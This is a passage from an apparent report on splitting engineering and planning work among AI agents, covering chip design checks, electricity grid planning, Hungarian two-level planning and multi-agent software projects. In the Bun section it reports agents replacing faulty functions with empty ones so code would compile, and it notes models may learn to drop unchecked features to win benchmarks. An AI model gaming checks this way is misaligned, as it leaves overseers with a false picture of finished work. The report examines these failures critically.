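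An equivalence checker also misses mistakes in the original design. If the original adder gives a wrong answer for one rare input, an equivalent adder gives the same wrong answer and passes the check. Engineers sometimes set the checker to ignore inputs that should never occur. If one does occur, the proof doesn't cover the result.

Equivalence doesn't cover speed either, and speed doesn't add up across blocks as area does. Suppose signals take 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 nanoseconds to pass through three blocks that share one clock. The slowest block limits the clock to a billion cycles a second. Making the first block twice as fast wouldn't speed up the clock, but cutting the third block's delay to 0.95 nanoseconds would let it run about 5 per cent faster. The planner therefore has to measure timing on the whole chip before it decides which block to improve next.

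The table shows the gains OpenAI reports and who stands behind each one.

| Design | Reported gain | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño's vector unit, which manages and runs parallel calculations | About 13% less standard-cell area | The design team's own estimate |
| Jalapeño's matrix unit | About 10% less standard-cell area | The design team's own estimate |
| AMD's flagship graphics processor | Up to 14% better power, performance and area | OpenAI names no verifier; AMD has adopted some of the changes |
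| AMD's next flagship general processor | Single-digit percentage gains in key blocks | AMD, according to OpenAI |

OpenAI also states that the first manufactured Jalapeño chips proved the changes. A working chip shows that the new circuits function, but the area saving is relative to what the design would have been without them. The percentage saved across the whole chip is also smaller than the percentage saved in a single unit. If the vector unit took up a fifth of the chip, for example, shrinking it by 13 per cent would save 2.6 per cent of the chip's area.

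For the graphics processor, AMD's use of the changes is better evidence than the figure of "up to 14%", which gives only the best result and doesn't separate power, performance and area. AMD has put some of the changes into a design it sent for manufacturing and others into its production files, and it would bear the cost of a faulty chip. OpenAI also describes the gains as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, but that comparison depends on how much AMD's engineers would have achieved without the model.

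Even with these reservations, the chip work is stronger evidence for splitting than the device projects are. The models had to improve circuits that specialists had already optimised, and they worked on blocks that could be strictly checked. The achievement is also narrower, because people had already set the boundaries between blocks.

### When the old design is no longer the standard

OpenAI's post also describes a test in which models could start a design from scratch. The test used two open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, which both run a simple instruction set called RISC-V. In the first task, a model received the code for a core and had to make the core run more instructions per second. In the second, the model received written requirements and templates showing how the core connects to the rest of the system, and chose the internal design itself.

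A core's speed depends on how many instructions it completes per clock cycle and how many cycles it runs per second. Suppose a change raises instructions per cycle from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the clock speed from 100 million to 80 million cycles per second. The core then completes 48 million instructions per second instead of 50 million. OpenAI therefore multiplied instructions per cycle, measured on test programs that the models had not seen, by an estimate of the highest clock speed.

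A simulation checked each core's outputs. A design scored zero if it failed a check or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. The fastest design that OpenAI observed for each core scored 1, and the other scores were relative to it.

With about 112,000 tokens per run, all five models scored higher on both cores when they worked from written requirements than when they improved an existing design. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at improving the existing designs. The full test included 9,881 runs.

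OpenAI suggests that the models may have done better partly because they had less to build. Designs written from the requirements could omit features of the original cores, such as extra instructions and *performance counters*, which record what a core is doing so that engineers can find out why a program is slow. These features do little for speed on the test programs, and the simulation did not require them.

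The average scores don't show how large that part is, because they include runs that scored zero. A model that fails half the time and otherwise scores 0.8 has the same average as one that always scores 0.4. The models may have produced faster cores from the requirements, or they may just have failed less often.

The criterion here was much weaker than in the AMD work. An equivalence checker would have rejected a core that dropped an instruction, because the core would no longer behave like the original. Written requirements catch such a change only if someone has written down the affected behavior and tested for it. But strict equivalence would also have ruled out most of the new designs, including good ones, because they divide the work into stages differently.

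OpenAI proposes requiring the missing features, setting a tighter area limit and checking the timing after a more realistic layout step. *CADEngBench* deals with the same risk in mechanical parts. Each of its 300 parts has hidden checks for features that must survive, so a model can't pass an editing task by making the requested change but damaging something else. For 164 of the parts, the test also simulates stress in the material.

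A company that wants a new design without losing old functions can have a model list every feature of the current product, then ask an engineer to mark each one "keep", "change" or "drop". The planner turns the features marked "keep" or "change" into success criteria. For the pump housing, the model might list a small hole that looks useless, and the engineer may be the only one who knows that it lets water drain out.

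### Specialists for design and production

OpenAI and Synopsys plan to train a specialist model, GPT-Synopsys, to use chip-design tools as an expert would. OpenAI has not given any results for it yet. The plan makes sense because the tools can evaluate large numbers of attempts, but the RISC-V test shows a risk in this kind of training. If the tools reward speed and don't check for a feature, a model may learn to leave the feature out. A company should test the finished model on requirements it wasn't trained on.

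In other projects, people make the judgements that the tools can't. Mazda and OpenAI are using models to generate shapes for the front of a car, simulate airflow and adjust the shapes to reduce drag. Mazda's engineers then judge the results for style and cost. Akihiro Nakata, a principal engineer at Mazda, says that simulating many versions helps show which features affect the aerodynamics. This could also help the company divide the work better. If only a few edges matter for drag, the aerodynamics team can set those and leave the rest to the designers. The project is still at the research stage.

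Chip Ganassi Racing uses OpenAI's models to turn scans of existing parts into editable CAD models and drawings. Its engineers check the dimensions and whether the part can be made. Innovation Post notes that a scan of the outside may not reveal heat treatment, surface finish or the tolerances a part needs to function. Even a CAD model that matches the scan perfectly may therefore lack information the workshop needs, which someone has to supply.

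A few companies are trying to automate the next step, turning a finished design into instructions for a factory. In *Q&A*, Begg (2026) interviews C-Infinity, whose AutoAssembler software converts CAD files into plans for the shop floor. These plans include the order of assembly, the kind of detail that was missing from Astra's device. Like an exam timetable, an assembly order is much easier to check than to find. A simulation checks it by adding the parts one at a time and looking for collisions.

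Rockwell Automation and NVIDIA sell software that simulates whole production lines, which a planner could use to check whether a new layout meets its hourly target. Vendors can explain what the software does, but a buyer also needs to know how well it predicts a particular line. The buyer can test this by first simulating a product the factory already makes and comparing the result with its actual output.

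## Planning national infrastructure

A government planning a power grid can't test its plan the way a factory can test its simulation on a product it already makes. The government builds only one version of the grid and may wait ten years to see how well it works. Parts of the plan are still easy to check, and the planner has to know which ones.

### Seven parts of a grid plan

The table divides up the ten-year expansion plan from the start of the report. The criteria are invented.

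| Sub-task | Possible criterion | Sound check | What only time can test | What people have to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Hourly demand for each region, with sources | Script, for completeness only | Whether the demand appears | Which growth to encourage |
| Generation mix | Supply meets forecast demand in every hour, at least cost | Solver | Fuel prices and weather | Which technologies and emissions to accept |
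| Power flow | All lines and voltages within their limits | Power-flow solver, for the cases entered | – | – |
| Single failures | The same limits hold after any one line or power station fails | Power-flow solver, one run per failure | – | How much reliability to pay for |
| Siting | No pylon within 100 m of a home | Mapping software | – | Whose view and land to affect |
| Cost | At most €12 billion | Script, for the addition only | Prices in later years | Who pays |
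| Consent | Every permit granted | Script, for missing permits | Whether appeals succeed | Whether to grant them |

Only the power-flow row is purely technical. The others need further splitting so that readers don't mistake a solver's check of the arithmetic for a check of the forecast behind it.

The demand forecast affects every other part of the plan. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, companies had asked to connect about 410 gigawatts (GW) of large new loads to the main Texas grid by March 2026, roughly eight times the grid's average demand in 2023. Many of these projects will probably never exist, but no checker can tell which. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2026) used the operator's adjusted forecast as an input in *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning*. In that forecast, annual demand rises by 155 per cent between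 2023 and 2035. If only half of that growth arrives, demand in 2035 will be 30 per cent below the forecast, and customers may have to pay for lines they don't need.

### Three answers to one question

Even the result of a technical check depends on how much physics the check includes. Suppose identical lines connect three towns, A, B and C, in a triangle. Each line can carry 50 megawatts (MW), and a power station at A supplies C.

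In an ordinary network, electricity divides between the paths according to their electrical resistance (strictly, their reactance), and nobody can choose the split. The path through B is twice as long as the direct line, so it takes a third of the power and the direct line takes two-thirds. The direct line therefore reaches its limit when the total is 75 MW. A simple model that treats the lines like roads would put the total at 100 MW, with 50 MW sent directly and 50 MW through B.

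Engineers also require the grid to survive the loss of any one component, a requirement they call the N−1 test. If one line fails, only one path is left, and it can carry 50 MW. The road model would allow twice the safe amount, even with every calculation done correctly.

### Language models on grid calculations

*Optimal power flow* means finding the cheapest way to run a network within its limits. In *VeraGrid-Agent*, Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi (2026) gave several models 150 multiple-choice questions that required this calculation for local networks. Without a solver, the models got 42.7 to 49.3 per cent right. When they could write the input for a solver, run it and read the results, they got 97.3 to 100 per cent right. The remaining errors came from misinterpretation during the reasoning, not from the solver. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) makes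 this division a rule, with the model interpreting the request and the solver calculating. One of its examples is a standard test network with 14 nodes, far smaller than a national grid.

A solver can't detect a problem in a case the agent never runs. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four agents used the ExaGO package for three kinds of study. They generally did well, but in the study of line failures, agents missed a failure that left no feasible way to run the network, which can mean a blackout. They had struggled to work out how to search for the "most critical" lines. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which needed the fewest rounds of the four, missed a critical failure.

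The agents also put cost ahead of feasibility, just because the prompt mentioned cost first. Any power engineer would consider a possible blackout worse than a higher bill, but nobody had written that down. Both faults are simple to fix. The planner can state the order of priority, and an ordinary program can simulate every single-component failure instead of letting a model choose which ones to test. *GridMind* (2025) describes an agent that simulates the loss of each transmission component, ties every figure it reports to the solver's output, and uses the language model to rank the results.

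*Unit commitment* is the problem of deciding which power stations to switch on and off, and when. *FrontierOR* (2026) includes a benchmark task in which a schedule must meet demand and reserve requirements, keep each station within its output limits, leave it on or off for a minimum time, and not change its output too fast. Scheduling 50 stations hourly for 24 hours involves 1,200 on-off choices.

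*Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) uses a language model to settle some of these choices before the solver starts. On test networks with 57, 73 and 118 nodes, this saved a substantial amount of time while costs stayed close to the lowest possible. It is a good use of an unreliable model because the solver keeps all the original constraints, so any schedule it returns is feasible. A bad guess can still make the schedule more expensive or leave the solver without one.

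In *Can Large Language Model Agents Balance Energy Systems?*, Ren, Lai and colleagues (2025) used a language model agent to guide choices on a test energy system with uncertain wind. Over ten trials, the average cost fell from $187.68 million to $185.58 million, or 1.1 per cent. Unmet demand fell by 26.3 per cent. In their reported saving of "1.1–2.7%", the lower figure is the average across trials and the higher is the best trial. The worst trial cost $188.65 million, 0.5 per cent more than without the agent.

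### Agents that plan whole electricity systems

There appears to be no documented case of a frontier model taking a national plan from its goal to official adoption. A November 2026 study by Lee and colleagues comes closest. In it, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 planned for Brazil, Mexico, South Africa, New York State and the central United States (divided into 40 zones). Each model worked on ten scenarios twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of specialists, for a total of 40 runs.

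The agents didn't draw up the plans directly. They chose which technologies to allow, how much of each, how long batteries should last and whether to strengthen local lines. A solver then found the cheapest investments and hourly operation for a full year within those choices. A second program simulated a simplified local network. The agents read the results, revised their choices and decided when to stop, while the system kept the cheapest design that met these criteria:

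- the solver returned a valid solution
- unmet demand was below 0.01 per cent
- local voltages stayed within 5 per cent of their nominal value, and currents stayed within the lines' limits
- emissions stayed under a fixed annual ceiling that the agents couldn't change

All 40 runs produced an accepted design. In a separate set of runs with a very loose emissions ceiling, one team of agents working on Texas removed a line upgrade to save 0.22 per cent. The simulation then showed three hours of low voltage, and the team put the upgrade back.

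It's less clear how much the agents contributed. In three of the ten scenarios, the annual costs of all four runs were within about $1,000 of each other, and in every scenario they were within 0.3 per cent. The starting design already allowed every technology up to its maximum. Narrowing those limits can't make the solver's best answer cheaper, so the agents could improve the result only through battery settings, cheaper local upgrades or designs that passed the local checks. A fixed script might have done nearly as well. Lee and colleagues recommend comparing the agents with one but did not do so.

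The next table compares the designs for 2035 with the countries' official plans.

| Total capacity in 2035 | Official plan | Agents' designs |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, wind | 49.6 GW | 120.2 GW |
| Brazil, solar | 29.2 GW, plus 78.1 GW of small installations | 96.7 GW |
| Brazil, batteries | 6.6 GW | 0 |
| South Africa, wind | 26.4 GW | 5.6–6.2 GW |
| South Africa, solar | 21.2 GW, plus 16.1 GW of small installations | 63.0–64.2 GW |

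The two sides use different assumptions, so these differences don't show that either is wrong. The model can't build new gas, coal or hydroelectric plants. Everything it selects is available immediately, with no construction schedule, financing or permits. But every design in the table passed every check, so a very wide range of plans can pass.

The study also left out several rows of the first table. It did not simulate power flows between zones in detail, test single failures or choose sites. It used the road model between zones, with added published limits on groups of lines that account for some of the missing physics. Its emissions rule shows why a goal has to be written as a constraint. When the ceiling was very loose, 28 of 40 matching designs emitted more than the ceilings set later, because nothing else in the problem made the solver limit emissions.

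### What operators have announced and measured

Grid operators have started with narrower tasks, mainly in *interconnection*, the process of studying whether and how a new power station can connect to the grid. PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 US states and Washington, DC. In April 2025, it announced a collaboration with Google and Tapestry, a Google project for electricity grids (PJM, 2025). POWER Magazine reported that the collaboration's tools would automate applications and data checks and bring separate grid models together on one platform.

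By October 2026, PJM was using one tool from the project, HyperQ. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, explains in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* that HyperQ reviews applications, including developers' proof that they control the land, and flags possible gaps for staff. Khan also stresses that human discretion matters more than ever in running the grid. In April, PJM (2026) expected HyperQ to shorten studies, but in August, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) said its effect still had to be evaluated. PJM has not yet published a measured benefit.

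Duke Energy, a US utility, uses agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) to prepare data and run existing simulation software. Its engineers make all the final decisions. According to AWS, preparation that took about two weeks now takes hours. This helps the engineers, but two weeks is less than 1 per cent of the median time that projects completed in 2025 had spent in the process, which T&D World reports was more than five years.

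The best comparison with a known result comes from software made by the company Pearl Street. Utility Dive quotes David Rosner, a federal energy regulator, who wrote that the software took ten days to reproduce a study that had taken the central US grid operator two years, with largely similar results. This is evidence for automating such studies, but it doesn't show what a language model can add, because Rosner describes the tool as automation software. "Largely similar" also leaves open whether the differences mattered.

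Other programmes are at an earlier stage. Larson reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US government's Genesis Mission is funding AI tools for grid operation and interconnection studies. Walton reports in *Machine Learning Curves* (2026) that the Texas grid operator is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for interconnection.

Faster studies may not lead to much more construction. POWER Magazine's *PJM’s First Reformed Queue Cycle Draws 811 Projects, 220 GW* gives PJM's figures for the 103 GW of projects that have signed connection agreements since 2020. Only 23 GW has entered service. Developers withdrew 26 GW after signing, and the remaining 54 GW needs nothing more from PJM but is often delayed. PJM reports that developers name permits as their greatest obstacle. PJM has an interest in pointing to causes outside its control,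 and long studies may have driven some projects away, but a better study can't speed up a project that has already passed its study and is waiting for a permit.

### Hungary's two-level plan

National planners used computers long before language models existed. In 1960s Hungary, ministries and a central Planning Office decided what industries should produce and where to invest. The economist János Kornai and the mathematician Tamás Lipták wanted to improve these plans without forcing the Planning Office to handle every detail.

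Kornai and Lipták (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, divided a linear planning problem for the whole economy between a centre and its sectors. As with the transformer quotas, the centre gave each sector a share of resources such as labour, materials and investment, and each sector reported what one more unit of each resource would be worth. Kornai and Lipták treated this exchange as a game in which each side responds to the average of the other's earlier moves, rather than using cuts to revise the shares. Averaging prevents wild swings but can take many rounds.

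The practical work began with separate industries. Kornai (1975), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, describes a five-year investment plan for cotton fabrics, a fifteen-year plan for man-made fibres, and a similar project for bauxite and aluminium. Economists were then preparing calculations for forty sectors and the first experiments on the whole economy. They aimed for methods "at least one degree better than the usual".

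The early calculations for the whole economy had little chance to change the plan, because they were finished after officials had completed it by traditional methods. Kornai blames the delay on difficulties with collecting data and computing. A fully detailed model could be solved only approximately, and a simpler one left out distinctions that planners cared about.

The planners did better in 1969 with a simpler model that grouped production into 23 sectors. In February, they used it to show that a proposal from the previous December was infeasible. Officials then asked what would make the plan feasible, how foreign trade could vary, and how much consumption could rise at the expense of investment. The delay between receiving a document and producing the model's results fell from two months to nine days. The Planning Office took the results seriously and cited them in its submission to political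 leaders, but they influenced only the outline of the 1971–75 plan, not the detailed version that went to parliament.

A laptop can now solve the full version of the 1969 model, with its 900 constraints and 649 variables, almost immediately, so computing is no longer the obstacle. Kornai also found that officials had to learn the model's "language" well enough to ask it questions. A language model could translate their questions, though it might leave out a constraint. Neither faster computing nor translation makes the figures from the sectors more accurate, and Kornai's book covers both random and "tendentious" errors in such estimates.

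This kind of theory had little effect in France, as in Hungary. The French economist Edmond Malinvaud also published models of decentralised planning. Andreff (2026), in *Edmond Malinvaud and the theory of decentralised planning*, concludes that they influenced neither French planning nor the reforms in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

### Knowledge that never reaches the centre

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) suggests a deeper reason for such failures. Much of the knowledge an economy needs consists of facts about a particular time and place, such as which cargo ship is sailing half empty. These facts are spread among millions of people, and many change before anyone could report them. Market prices let people act on such facts without anyone collecting them. *Janos Kornai*, a study of the economist's career, reports that he leaned towards this view,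 although he had helped invent one of the best planning procedures.

Two-level planning answers part of the objection, because sectors keep their details and report only what more resources would be worth to them. But a sector that exaggerates this value gets a larger share, as the southern region did when its model set the value of transformers too high. Language models help with another part, since they can read thousands of applications and letters that officials don't have time to read, though they can't read information that nobody has written down or that a developer withholds.

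A developer may know, for example, that its battery project will probably lose its funding. PJM now asks for proof of site control and a substantial financial commitment before it studies a project. A simple calculation shows how a deposit can reveal what the developer knows. Suppose a finished project would earn €20 million, and the developer loses its deposit if it doesn't build. If q is the chance that it builds and D is the deposit in millions, applying is worthwhile when

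20q > (1 − q)D

With a deposit of €1 million, it pays a developer to apply if the project's chance of success is above 5 per cent. With a deposit of €10 million, the chance has to be above 33 per cent. The deposit discourages developers from applying with doubtful projects, so the operator doesn't need to find out why a project is doubtful. It also shuts out small companies with good projects but little cash, and somebody has to decide whether that is fair.

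Hayek's argument is strong against a planner that tries to gather all the information in one place, but weaker against one that uses prices, deposits and local decisions as parts of the plan. A grid needs some central decisions anyway, because a new line changes the power flows on lines that belong to other companies.

### Problems without an agreed test

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) calls questions of public policy *wicked* because people disagree about what the problem is, and each definition already suggests a solution. No test shows that such a problem is solved, every attempt has lasting consequences, and answers are better or worse rather than true or false. Even perfect knowledge of every household and company would not settle whether to build pylons in a valley.

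This directly challenges contract-first decomposition. The usual reply is that the planner can split off the checkable parts while accountable people settle the goals. Suppose a government needs a new power line through a valley and can either put it on pylons for €300 million or bury it for €1.2 billion. A solver can check that both versions carry the power after any single failure, and engineers can estimate the repair times. A minister can then decide whether protecting the view is worth the extra €900 million, so the reply works well up to this point.

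Then residents propose a route under the sea, which nobody had considered. It changes the cost, the power flows and the list of people affected, so the planner has to repeat most of the checks. The minister may also find that "lowest cost" was never quite what the government wanted. The planning cycle starts with a fixed written goal, but people often work out their goals by looking at the options, so the planner has to bring them new results and allow the goal to change. Someone with the authority to change the goal should make that decision, rather than a model reinterpreting it.

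Technical criteria can also contain political decisions. Lee and colleagues allow 0.01 per cent of annual demand to go unmet. If the shortage is shared equally, everyone loses power for about 53 minutes a year. The same total would also allow a region with a tenth of the demand to lose power for almost nine hours while everyone else lost none. A solver can check a limit on the total or on each region, but how to share the shortage is a political decision. If nobody raises it, whoever wrote the criterion has made that decision without being held accountable for it.

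The solver can still inform such decisions. In Lee and colleagues' model of New York in 2035, the strict emissions ceiling raised the annual cost from about $6.8 billion to $8.4 billion. Legislators can argue about whether the emissions reduction is worth $1.6 billion a year, and critics can challenge the assumptions behind that figure. The planner should give officials several feasible plans, with the cost of each and the people it affects, because a single recommended plan would leave them little to decide.

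A national plan also affects people who never agreed to it, so accountability is more demanding than in a company. The service manager who rejects a removable pump cover answers to an employer, while a minister who approves a power line has to give reasons in public, and the people beside the line may be able to object, appeal to a court or vote the government out. They can do these things only if the government publishes the forecast, the criteria and the rejected alternatives while the route can still be changed.

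## Software projects built by many agents

The longest records of agents dividing up real work come from software, because programmers can usually test a change in minutes and undo it in seconds, and version control (software that stores every earlier state of a project) logs each step. A government can't take down a new power line just to see whether another route works better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed almost a million actions by agents built on the company's models. Nearly half were in software engineering, and only 0.8 per cent of all actions appeared irreversible.

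### Moving Bun to another language

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers must specify when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program slowly fills the computer's memory, and if it releases the same piece twice, it can crash. Rust, another language, releases memory automatically, and its compiler (the program that turns code into a runnable form) rejects many of these mistakes. Moving to Rust would therefore give Bun a stronger checker.

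In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May. He was the only engineer supervising them. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, and he mostly used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. The result was a written guide that every agent had to follow, so that separately translated files would fit together. He tried the process on three files, then ran it on all 1,448. He divided the work differently at each stage:

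1. **By file**, to translate the code.
2. **By crate**, a part of a Rust project that compiles separately, to fix about 16,000 compiler errors.
3. **By command**, to get each of Bun's functions to run.
4. **By test file**, to get the whole test suite to pass.

About 50 scripted workflows ran these stages, with up to 64 agents at once. Typically, one agent made a change, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled but freed memory that another part of the program was still using.

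The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million comparisons between actual and expected results. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could be run unchanged on the Rust version. As with the chip blocks, the old version set the standard for the new one, though tests are a weaker check than a proof of equivalence.

The first problem came within minutes, when agents sharing one copy of the project ran version-control commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Sumner had to ban those commands. The next problem was that the crates depended on one another in circles, which Rust doesn't allow, and it took further workflows to work out where the code belonged. Then some agents made crates compile by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, which left the work undone. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph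 to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

The finished port passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs an action written inside an assertion (a built-in check), but in the Rust version, the compiler removed both the assertion and the action from the public release. Another came from an agent using a temporary value of 64 in place of 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The agent had marked the value as temporary in a comment, so a script that searched for such comments could have found it.

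During most of the 11 days, Sumner read the workflows' output and, when he found a mistake, changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He also compared much of the new code with the old, checked that the tests were really running, and decided when to merge it. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, though he says he would never have spent a year on it. The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. It is also in use: Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

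### A C compiler without a planner

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes another Anthropic project, in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler without internet access. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three kinds of processor.

Each agent chose its own problem, usually the next most obvious one, and claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder. No planner divided the work. If two agents claimed the same problem, the version-control system made the second choose another. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test.

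Dividing the work among agents stopped working when they tried to build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That was a single large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files that the new compiler had handled. If one file in 1,000 is faulty, for example, halving the set of suspect files with each build finds it in about ten builds. The agents could divide the kernel only once they had a way to check part of it, as one would expect from contract-first decomposition.

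Some files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for faulty pairs. New features kept breaking old ones. Carlini made the agents test each change more strictly before adding it, but the problem never fully went away.

He spent most of his effort on the tests and on how the agents received the results. For example, he kept the test output short so that it wouldn't fill the agents' context. He also added a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 per cent of the tests, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing.

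The compiler passes 99 per cent of most test suites, but even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations off. It also relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, because its own output for that step was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had already produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. A planner that relied only on those suites would have accepted it. Chris Lattner, who has built several widely used compilers, reviewed the code for the 2026 version. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Lattner was generally impressed and thought that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates writing code.

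### What goes wrong in failed runs

Successful projects like these show a few failures in detail. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for common patterns in a much larger set of runs. Six experts first read 150 records from five systems and noted what had gone wrong. The records averaged over 15,000 lines each. The team used these notes to build MAST, a list of 14 types of failure. Three experts then labelled small samples independently and revised the definitions until they agreed closely, reaching 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

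OpenAI's model o1 then labelled 1,642 records from seven systems. The table shows how the failures divided.

| Group | Share | Most common failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design ("specification" in earlier versions) | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%); not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%); breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%); drifting from the task (7.4%); not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
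| Verification | 24% | Wrong verification (9.1%); missing or incomplete verification (8.2%); stopping too early (6.2%) |

The shares depend on how the failures are grouped. The coordination group includes agents acting against their own reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without that failure, the group's share falls to about 19 per cent. The labels are also imperfect. In a test against the experts, o1 missed 23 per cent of the failures they had marked, and 17 per cent of the failures it reported were ones the experts had not marked.

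ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, produced a chess program that passed review because it compiled, although nobody had tested it against the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the overall goal, ChatDev's success on a set of programming tasks improved by 15.6 per cent with the same model.

Most of these records come from GPT-4 models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the same list on newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 59 per cent of its failed runs and 71 per cent of its successful ones, so repeating steps, the most common failure in the table, may often be harmless. In failed runs, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had high rates of nearly every kind of failure, while Gemini's rates were lower.

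*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that can consult a stronger model. Verification failures were still common on programming problems. When something other than the agent decided when to consult, the agent often ignored the advice, which was a new problem. The paper warns that its labels describe the remaining failures but don't show what caused them.

Even people find these causes hard to label. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with software experience chose the main failure from only four categories, and their agreement was 0.62 on a similar scale. Small differences between shares therefore mean little. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without an error message, so many failures are easy to miss.

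The list may also fit poorly when a planner hires agents from other companies. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some failures arise only when agents serve different people and hold private information. A company can instead build a list from its own records, as *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) proposes, though MAST remained a strong baseline in its experiments.

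### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents in their everyday work. By mid-August, they were using 3.1 working days of agent time for each day of human work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small part of the agents' output. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones.

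Anthropic found that its staff intervened 3.3 times per Claude Code session in December 2025, down from 5.4 in August, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. The model may have improved, or the staff may have learned to give better instructions.

Beginners let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns* (stretches of work between a person's messages), compared with 5 per cent for beginners. They seem to approve less in advance and watch for trouble instead. If turns are independent, a 9 per cent rate gives a task of eight turns a 53 per cent chance of at least one interruption. The low rate per turn is therefore compatible with OpenAI's finding that people intervened in most long tasks.

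Users sometimes intervene for reasons other than a mistake by the agent. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 per cent because the user had changed the requirements. Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures don't show how many errors both the person and the agent missed.

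### Why a factory may not get the same results

Sumner and Carlini both work for the company whose models they used, so their accounts, like those of the hardware projects, may favour successes. Sumner didn't at first expect the port to work, and he might not have written about it if it had failed. Carlini's account is a partial exception because he also reports how earlier models fell short when he gave them the same task.

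Neither project had a comparison group. Nobody ported Bun by hand or ran the agents without the two reviewers, so nobody knows how much time the agents saved or which precautions mattered. Sumner's figure of three engineers for a year is an informed guess.

Both projects, like Cursor's SQLite test, rebuilt something that already worked, so most of the success criteria existed before the agents started. Bun's suite contains 60,624 tests on Linux. If each took half an hour to write, one person would need about 17 years to write them all. A factory or ministry would have to write its own criteria first, and the SWE-bench audits showed that even tests reviewed by experts can be wrong.

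Software also allows many more attempts. The Bun port went through 135 test builds before Sumner merged it. If the pump company had to buy a new €90,000 mould for each attempt, 135 attempts would cost about €12 million. The company could run most of those attempts in simulation, but the results would then depend on how well the simulation matches a real casting.

Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, compare and review before release. In law, medicine or finance, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, people may keep approving each of an agent's steps for longer than they do in software.
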